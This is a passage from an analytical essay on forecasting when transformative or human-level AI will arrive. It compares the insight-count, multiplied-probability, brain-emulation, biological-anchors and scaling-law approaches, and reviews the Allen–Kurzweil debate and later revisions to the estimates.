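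To get a date from the line, a forecaster also needs to know what share of the necessary insights people already have. If insights have arrived at a steady pace for 81 years and people now have 80% of them, the rest will take about 20 years. If people have half, the rest will take another 81 years, and if they have a tenth, more than 700. Nobody knows the share, so the group lets users enter their own beliefs about it or choose a Pareto distribution. Epoch AI reports resulting chances of 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after 3000.

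The straight line is doubtful too. It is too optimistic if researchers have already found the easiest insights, but growing numbers of researchers, and AI itself, may find the remaining ones faster. A steady pace since 1945 is weak evidence that the pace will continue, because the number of researchers grew enormously over that time. If it took that growth to keep the pace steady, the pace would drop once the growth stopped. Somebody also has to judge which discoveries were significant, which is easier for old discoveries than for recent ones. When Epoch AI's staff combined five models, they gave this one 3% of the weight and Davidson's 28%.

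Another of the five leaves out the history of AI and builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, who looked at how many times the world economy doubled between past shifts to much more productive ways of working. Treating transformative AI as the next such shift gives a probability of 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100, close to Davidson's 11% and 20%. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both methods spread their probabilities over centuries and neither uses evidence about what AI can do.

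### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed what would have to happen by 2043, gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. Their definition is stricter than the usual one for transformative AI because it requires machines that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at a competitive price.

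They gave a 60% chance that people invent the necessary algorithms in time and a 40% chance that people find a way to make AI learn faster than humans do. They gave 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a huge expansion in the supply of chips and power. The product of these five probabilities is about 1.1%. They also gave a 38% chance that no regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or economic depression derails progress, which lowers the overall probability to 0.4%.

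Uncertainty about the missing idea explains little of this low figure. If the algorithms were certain to arrive, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. It would reach about 10% if fast learning and low running costs were also certain.

Critics object that the steps are not independent. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is 3%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy, which would give each step a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that AI is hard, which would give each step a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five happen is now 30%. This is because success at the first step is good evidence that AI is easy, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If the successes continue, each later step has a chance of about 90%.

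Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their probabilities to be conditional in this way, but this is hard to do properly. To estimate the price of running human-level AI, they had to imagine a world where researchers have already invented the algorithms and made them learn quickly, and ask what else would probably be true there. That world would probably have richer AI companies, with more engineers trying to cut costs and AI that could help them.

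A commenter on the forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* suggested that the forecast may count the same risk twice. Its 60% probability for algorithms already seemed to include the many ways that complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later steps lowered the odds again in case the algorithms did not work in a realistic amount of time.

The deadline is 2043, so none of the steps has been settled yet. The 60% for algorithms still looks reasonable to someone who thinks an idea is missing, but someone who thinks present methods are enough would put it close to 100%. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of finding one missing idea between 2026 and 2043 would be 82%, falling to 51% for two ideas in sequence and 24% for three.

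The 16% for running costs, the lowest figure in the chain, now looks harder to defend. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. But the newest systems do much more computation per task than GPT-3.5 did, so we can't infer from that fall what human-level AI would cost. The 40% for fast learning looks low for mathematics and programming, where a system can practise on many problems at once and check its answers. It is easier to defend for work like running the café in Stockholm, where a mistake may take days to show up. The robot step is needed only because of the forecast's target, so a forecaster who asks about remote jobs can drop it, though on the original figures this too raises the total only to 0.7%.

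## Whether the mind must be understood before it can be matched

A missing idea might take a few years to find if it is a better way to train neural networks, or a century if it is a scientific theory of how people think. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI needs such a theory. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", attacked the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

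### Kurzweil's curve and the complexity brake

Kurzweil expected the singularity in about 2045. He says in *The Singularity* that he began studying technology trends because most inventors fail through bad timing. The trends convinced him that computing and other information technologies improve exponentially, a pattern he named the law of accelerating returns. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* predicts that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote it.

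The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length. Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law extrapolates from the past and may not continue to hold. They argued that running the same software on faster computers would not produce a superhuman mind. That would require much smarter software, and writing it would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which they said researchers had barely begun to acquire.

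Allen and Greaves doubted that scientists would understand the mind quickly. In passages reprinted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they describe a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. Breakthroughs are also unpredictable, especially in fields like neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research. They expected that at the end of the century people would "still be wondering if the singularity is near".

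The brake is plausible, but it does not by itself imply a late date. Suppose each step towards a theory of cognition takes twice as much work as the one before. If annual research stayed constant, each step would also take twice as long. If annual research doubled every ten years, the steps would come about once a decade and ten more would take a century, but if it doubled every two years, ten more would take 20 years. Allen and Greaves gave no such figures. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) makes much the same criticism, that without measurements of progress it is hard to tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

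### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book. He defended his law by comparing it to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that the overall trend of invention is likewise predictable, despite the uncertainty of each invention.

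This comparison suits a trend made up of many small advances, because quick advances offset slow ones. For a hundred small improvements to chips, made in sequence at the same hazard rate, the standard deviation of the total wait is 10% of its mean. For a single missing idea it is 100%, because there are no other advances to offset a delay. Kurzweil could therefore be right about the price of computation without knowing when anyone would have the missing idea.

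He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, people look harder for the next. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by then the pressure to find a replacement had grown. Such pressure is a good reason to expect more searching, but it doesn't guarantee success. Fusion researchers have been under pressure for decades and still haven't built a commercial power plant.

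Allen and Greaves had stressed how intricate the brain is. Kurzweil replied that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, too little to specify each one individually. He argued that the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns over and over, and that experience must supply the rest, as it can for an AI system.

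The genome's size limits how long the brain's design can be, but the design could still be very hard to find. A program of 50 million bytes is small by modern standards, yet there are 2 to the power of 400 million possible programs of that length, and almost all of them are useless. The genome also works only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to read it.

Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves that researchers should understand what the brain's parts do, not just simulate the whole. He wanted researchers to learn how types of neuron and larger modules work, then use the results to guide AI. He disagreed with Allen and Greaves mainly about how long this would take.

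### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that human engineers could probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined two versions of this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

In one version, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second (though the inputs they list give a low end nearer 10^34). The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16, and even another century of Moore's law would not have made up the difference. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knew whether that would cut the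 computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

The other version of the argument needs no simulation. The reasoning is that if a blind process like evolution produced intelligence, then intelligence cannot be extremely hard to produce, and clever engineers should manage it too. But if evolution had failed, no one would have been here to observe it. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved, just as they would if it evolved on nearly all of them.

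Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Someone who had thought easy and hard evolution equally likely would then consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology almost entirely from our existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether evolving it is easy or hard, so our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis.

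Someone who prefers self-sampling can still learn from events that were not needed to produce us. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence independently. This is evidence that evolving tool use from a simple nervous system is not extremely unlikely. It is weaker evidence about how likely neurons were to evolve, since all these animals inherited them, or how likely crow-level intelligence is to develop into human intelligence.

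The timing of human evolution helps a little more. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the whole period T in which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets that complete them all, the chance of having finished by an earlier time t is

(t/T)^n.

Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years on a planet that may be habitable for about 5.6 billion. If evolution had to pass one hard (very unlikely) step to produce humans, the chance of their appearing this early is about four in five. The chance falls to one in five with seven hard steps and one in a hundred with twenty. Our history therefore probably did not include dozens of hard steps, though a few remain quite possible. More than one is also unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

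Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. That seems reasonable, but even without the selection effect, the argument would give no date. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals. Anyone who expects engineers to be much quicker needs a separate reason, such as the pace of AI progress so far.

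### Copying a brain

Another way around the missing science is whole brain emulation, or scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and model systems they do not understand, and that they will be able to do this with human brains within the century if scanners keep improving. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, the economist Robin Hanson compared emulation to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can make the new machine behave like the old one without knowing how the program works.

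Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection. They wrote that even with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, one must know how the parts function together to simulate its flight. They said that hundreds of attempts to simulate neurons had failed for lack of such knowledge. Hanson found this confused. He replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* that people need to understand a system to know which details they can leave out, but not if they can keep every detail, just as they can replay a song without understanding music.

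But the people who designed sound recording knew what a recording had to capture, because they knew which frequencies the human ear can hear. Nobody knows which details of the brain a copy would have to capture, and scanners miss too many details to copy them all. Timothy B. Lee made a related objection in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011). He argued that a transistor can stand for a simple logical operation because engineers built it that way, but each neuron is a complicated living system, and he saw no reason to think a simple model would ever be accurate enough.

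Hanson's best answer is that brains process signals. A signal processor has to work despite irrelevant disturbances, so most of what happens inside a neuron should make no difference to the result. This is a good reason to expect a simpler model to exist, but we cannot use it to work out which details the model needs.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the standard plan for emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether the mind must be understood before it can be matched. They assumed that a simulation at some intermediate level of detail would reproduce everything that matters about a brain, that scientists could understand the components at that level well enough to model them, and that some present or future computer could run the model. They expected attempts at emulation to test these assumptions.

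Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. Nobody knows how much brain function depends on particular proteins, on hormones and other chemical signals, or on brain cells other than neurons. Electron microscopes, which produce nearly all detailed wiring maps, capture little of this chemistry.

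The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring map can leave out. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but today's models reproduce some of the worm's behaviours without being faithful copies of it. Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging, because researchers have used its map to build whole-brain models that correctly predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Allen and Greaves were therefore too pessimistic about what a map can do without a theory, although Zanichelli and colleagues agree with them that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem.

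Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because the animal has to be alive. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice the best recordings cover about 1%. The largest piece of human brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. People fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping gives a rough idea of the timescale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, halving roughly every five years. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the halving continued at the same rate, the total would not reach $1 billion until the 2090s. This estimate is crude because human neurons are much harder to trace than a young fish's, while AI is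 making tracing much cheaper. Even a complete map would have to be combined with a model of how the neurons behave.

### Engines before thermodynamics

Machine learning avoids the missing science in a different way. Engineers choose the general form of a network, the data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers to reduce that error. Nobody writes down the rules for translating a sentence or proving a theorem, and researchers can explain only fragments of how a trained network does either. This process is more like breeding than the deliberate programming Allen and Greaves had in mind.

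Other technologies have worked before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of what such engines can do, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. Engine builders had worked without those laws for more than a century, mostly by trial and error.

The theory was still useful once it came. It implies that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of its heat into work, where H and C are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 21%. Newcomen's engine achieved about 1% at best, so later engineers could see how much improvement was possible. AI researchers have no comparable formula for how far present methods can go.

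Newcomen did have some science to draw on. His engine used the weight of the atmosphere to push down a piston, and people had learned only in the previous century that air has weight and can do this. It is unclear how much of that research he knew. But the example suggests that a technology can depend on an earlier discovery even when it arrives long before the theory that fully explains it.

Aeroplanes are a similar case, and they make Allen and Greaves's bird a risky example, since people learned to fly without simulating one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary optimist before the first aeroplane says that once engines deliver more power for their weight than a bird's muscles, only a few years of detailed work will remain. A doubter answers that nobody knows what the key variables are. The optimist was right that birds' intricacy did not matter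 much, but a powerful engine alone would not have been enough, because the Wrights also had to measure lift for themselves and learn to steer.

### What has arrived since 2011

Allen and Greaves claimed that much smarter software would need a prior science of cognition. For a wide range of abilities, they were wrong. Machines now hold conversations, translate, write long programs and achieve gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and no scientific account of how people do these things came first. Brain research did contribute, since the artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one and studies of vision in cats inspired an early design for networks that recognise images. But this is far less than the understanding Allen and Greaves thought necessary, or the detailed study of the brain that Kurzweil wanted as a guide.

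How much this should change a forecast depends on which version of the claim the forecaster held. Suppose someone in 2011 gave a 60% chance that every advanced mental ability needs a science of cognition, and thought machines had a 10% chance of reaching today's level by 2026 if this was true and a 50% chance if it was false. Machines did reach that level, which should lower the 60% to about 23%. A forecaster who thought only some abilities need such a science, perhaps learning a new job from a few days' experience, had no particular reason to expect machines to fail at translation or mathematics, so their successes there are little evidence either way.

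There is a selection effect here too. Any ability that machines have acquired without a science of cognition must be one that did not require it. If other abilities do require it, machines still do them badly, and nobody can tell from a list of successes how many there are.

Even if AI can advance without a theory of the mind, it may still need new ideas. Researchers had several important ones after 2011, including the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since. Simply scaling up the networks of 2011 might not have achieved much. The critics who think present methods lack something essential may be asking for another idea as important as the transformer, which could take far less time to find than a science of cognition.

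Even an idea of that size can take decades to find. Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for half a century when James Watt, repairing a small model of one in Glasgow, noticed how much steam it wasted reheating the cylinder at every stroke. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which cut the coal an engine needed by more than half. He had no theory of thermodynamics, and the mine owners who used the engines had not known that an idea was missing.

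## How much computation human-level AI needs

If human-level AI requires no new ideas, its date depends mainly on how much computation it takes to train and how soon developers can afford it. Forecasters usually estimate the amount from the human brain, because it is their only working example.

### What a brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. His most direct method counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

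Carlsmith compared this with three other methods. One scales up from parts of the brain whose function scientists understand fairly well, such as the retina. Another uses the amount of information neurons can pass to each other. The third uses the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to erasing about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. These figures assume that the right software already exists, and they exclude the computation needed for training.

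Most of the uncertainty is about how much of what happens inside a neuron affects behaviour, so counting synapses more carefully would not narrow the range of estimates much. The same question is an obstacle to brain emulation. The obvious test would be to simplify a working model of a brain until it got worse at its tasks, but nobody has such a model. Even a precise answer would describe only how the brain does the job. A machine might need far less computation, just as a pocket calculator does long division with far less than a person uses.

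### Six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the estimate of the brain's computation to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

She started from 10^15 operations a second for the brain and raised it to 10^16, on the view that engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's. From the proportions of existing networks, she inferred that a model doing this much work would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bigger networks also need more data. Her formula for the training computation is

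F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how the need for data grows with size. She took α to be about 0.8.

H is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This may be about a second for a model that predicts the next word, or years for one that has to learn a profession. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, a range of nine orders of magnitude, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons.

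Her other three anchors replace some or all of this formula. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 operations a second by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach 32, giving 10^24, and then multiplies the result by about 1,000, partly because AI models learn from far more data than a child does. The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each doing 10,000 operations a second, like a tiny worm, for 10^16 seconds. The genome anchor keeps the formula and a horizon of years, but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million.

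| Anchor | Median training computation, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are her own judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because it implied that companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI in 2019, and none had done so.

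Cotra set aside the 10% in the last row for the possibility that every anchor is too low. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. By her estimate, its training used less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of evolution, yet it played far better than the earliest animals with neurons could have. This is good evidence that engineers can do better than evolution at games with quick and clear feedback, but weaker evidence about abilities that machines did not have in 2020. Someone who thinks present methods lack something essential would want a much higher percentage.

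### When developers could afford it

Cotra got dates by projecting how much computation a developer could buy. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.

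While all three trends continue, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. By 2050, the largest affordable run would be equivalent to roughly 10^35 operations using 2020 methods, a little above the medium-horizon anchor. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The model assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if every anchor was too low, so its forecast cannot rise above 90% before 2100. Her 80% interval therefore has no end date within the century.

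She was also less sure of her inputs than the interval suggests. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative settings moved the median to 2090 and her aggressive ones to 2040.

### From orders of magnitude to years

How many years the doubt comes to depends on the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. If training computation grows by a factor c each year and algorithms make each operation worth a times as much, D orders of magnitude of doubt about the requirement become

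D / log10(c × a) years.

With c = 5 and a = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, an uncertainty of ten orders of magnitude in the compute needed becomes an uncertainty of about 8.5 years in when it will be available. If effective compute grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the same range would span about 33 years.

Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude, and the uncertainty grows when that range is used to estimate training computation. In Cotra's formula, a model that does ten times as many operations also has ten times as many parameters, and so needs about six times as much data. The range for training computation therefore spans about seven orders of magnitude, a difference of six years at the fast rate and 24 at the slow one.

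Effective compute might grow at the slow rate if investment stopped growing. Much of the growth in computation comes from rising budgets, which cannot keep rising for long. A developer that spent $1 billion on a training run and increased that 2.5-fold every year would be spending 1% of American GDP in a little over six years. With flat budgets, developers would still gain from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If chips gave 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year and algorithms improved 1.5-fold, effective compute would double annually, or grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

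A slowdown therefore widens the range of plausible arrival dates, even if the scientific uncertainty stays the same. Suppose the computation required is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above what developers can manage at the end of 2026. At the fast rate, each year covers about 12% of that range, and the 80% interval for when developers reach the requirement runs from 2027 to 2034. If growth drops to the slow rate after 2030, each later year covers only 3%, and the interval extends to 2045. This is one reason a forecaster can think human-level AI quite likely by 2030 and still allow for a long wait if it has not come by then.

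Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, changed only the growth assumptions in Cotra's model. In 2022, the institute had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about chip prices, spending and algorithms. With their answers, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only about every eight years, from about $35 million in the mid-2020s. GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million, came out less than five months after they finished.

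### Growth since 2020

The annual growth rates of fivefold for training computation and threefold for algorithms hold up reasonably well. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training computation has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a range that includes fivefold. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a lower figure from a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of company plans. Crox found that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a total of 10.7-fold. At that rate, ten orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the computation required correspond to 9.7 years instead of 8.5, a small difference compared with the uncertainty itself.

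Cotra had expected much slower growth. Alexander puts her forecast at 3.6-fold a year for everything combined, though her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only 2.5-fold. By either figure, most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower still, because researchers could not optimise for it directly. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

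The dates depend heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. If effective compute had grown 2.5-fold a year from there, it would reach the lifetime anchor's median in 2031, the medium-horizon anchor's in about 2048 and the evolution anchor's in 2064. At 10.7-fold a year, the dates would be 2024, 2031 and 2037, which narrows the gap between the earliest and latest from 33 years to 13. If the faster rate is right, the absence of transformative AI in 2026 is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, though Cotra had given that anchor only 5% weight.

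Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model also lets AI speed up research. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the median moved to 2030, just outside the 80% interval in Cotra's original forecast. Alexander adds that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones roughly cancel and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same median.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had earlier pointed out that Cotra's distribution for the computation required covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, while she had spent relatively little time on how fast prices, algorithms and budgets would change. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the safety organisation Apollo Research, had also objected that she used single values for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms. A range for each would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended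 on them.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure for algorithms is disputed. It comes largely from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

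Earlier estimates implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models got. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in published research contributed a further factor of less than ten, so the total was below 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

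Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. In further experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from modest in small models to very large in big ones. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

If they are right, c and a in the formula above are not independent. Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress happened because developers were building bigger models, and that part would fade if they stopped. A slump in investment would then lower both rates at once. Their result also suggests that algorithmic progress is less smooth than a yearly average implies, since one discovery, the transformer, supplied most of the gain over 11 years.

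Aaron Scher argued for a far higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), where he estimated that the computation needed to match an existing model may be falling as much as 60-fold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, that rate would turn ten orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the computation needed into about four years of uncertainty about the date, compared with 14 years at Gundlach and colleagues' 1.5-fold rate. But developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which makes it much easier to match existing models and helps much less in surpassing them. The date of human-level AI depends more on progress at the frontier, and the 60-fold figure is probably much too high for that.

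### Whether brains are the right yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach of basing AI forecasts on biological computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and machines use power so differently that a brain's power use is no guide to what a machine would need, and he thinks the same is true of computation.

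His essay describes an earlier forecast of this kind. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^13 operations a second, and expected machines to do it by around 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but nobody knew how to make it think. Cotra's method avoids Moravec's main mistake, because she counts the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to training too. If researchers found a much better method than the ones they had in 2020, the anchors would be little help in estimating how much computation it needed.

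Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the forecast does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the method but still found it useful. He treats training one enormous model as the brute-force route to transformative AI. If that route would work with a given amount of computation, transformative AI should arrive by the time people can afford that amount, and any cleverer route would only make it arrive sooner.

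This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves only an upper bound on the date. The anchors cannot rule out an early date, because Yudkowsky may be right that somebody will find a method that needs less computation. They limit how late the date can be only for people who already believe that present methods would work at some scale. For anyone else, the 10% in the last row of the table is what matters, and we cannot work out from the brain's biology how large it should be.

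Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), his first essay on the dispute, Alexander noted that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky reasoned that either current methods would pay off soon or people would find better ones in the meantime. Alexander concludes that, so far, current methods have paid off. The largest change since 2020, training models to work through a problem at length before they answer, seems to him too small to count as a new paradigm.

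Progress since 2020 also bears on the effective horizon, Cotra's biggest uncertainty. The horizon measures how much experience a model needs for each lesson in training, not how long a task it can do afterwards. Alexander argues that an anchor based on seconds must be wrong because AI already completes tasks that take people hours, but this treats the horizon as task length. Models that got most of their training from predicting the next word, a lesson that takes about a second, now do programming that would take a person a day. That suggests short lessons carry over to long tasks better than many people feared, which if anything supports the short-horizon anchor. Developers have since added training on longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much each kind of training contributed.

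### Later revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, a lower bar than the one she had pictured in 2020. She also thought that training on long tasks might be less necessary than she had assumed, and neither change in her thinking came from a better measurement of the brain.

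Other forecasts based on computation have moved the same way. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasts now centre on the 2030s, and recommend that independent researchers test them as rigorously as climate or economic models are tested.

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were already much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

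## Extending measured trends without a theory behind them

Cotra's method required at least a rough estimate of how much computation a transformative model would need. Many forecasters now skip that step. They measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. This gives a date only if the trend continues and the forecaster knows which point on it counts as human-level AI.

### From prediction error to ability

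The best-established trend in AI is the scaling law for language models. In the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, it is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is a model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and a determine how much error comes from the model being too small, and B and b determine how much comes from having too little data. Researchers find all five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

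Hoffmann and colleagues' constants predict an error of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted error to 1.81. Predicting the next token is roughly as hard for the smaller model as picking from seven equally likely options, and for the larger one as picking from six. The formula doesn't predict what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

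In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did little better than guessing and models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent. If most abilities appear this way, today's scores are a poor guide to how close a model is to gaining the next ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. As its accuracy on each step improves gradually from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score jumps from 11% to 35% to 90%.

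Later work partly supports both sides. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews attempts to predict large models from small ones, better scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the other 28 tasks, performance either worsened as the models' prediction error fell, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend.

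Small changes in method also mattered. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may fix some of these problems. One test seemed to have no trend because the models in that experiment were too similar, and a trend appeared when the experiment included a wider range of models.

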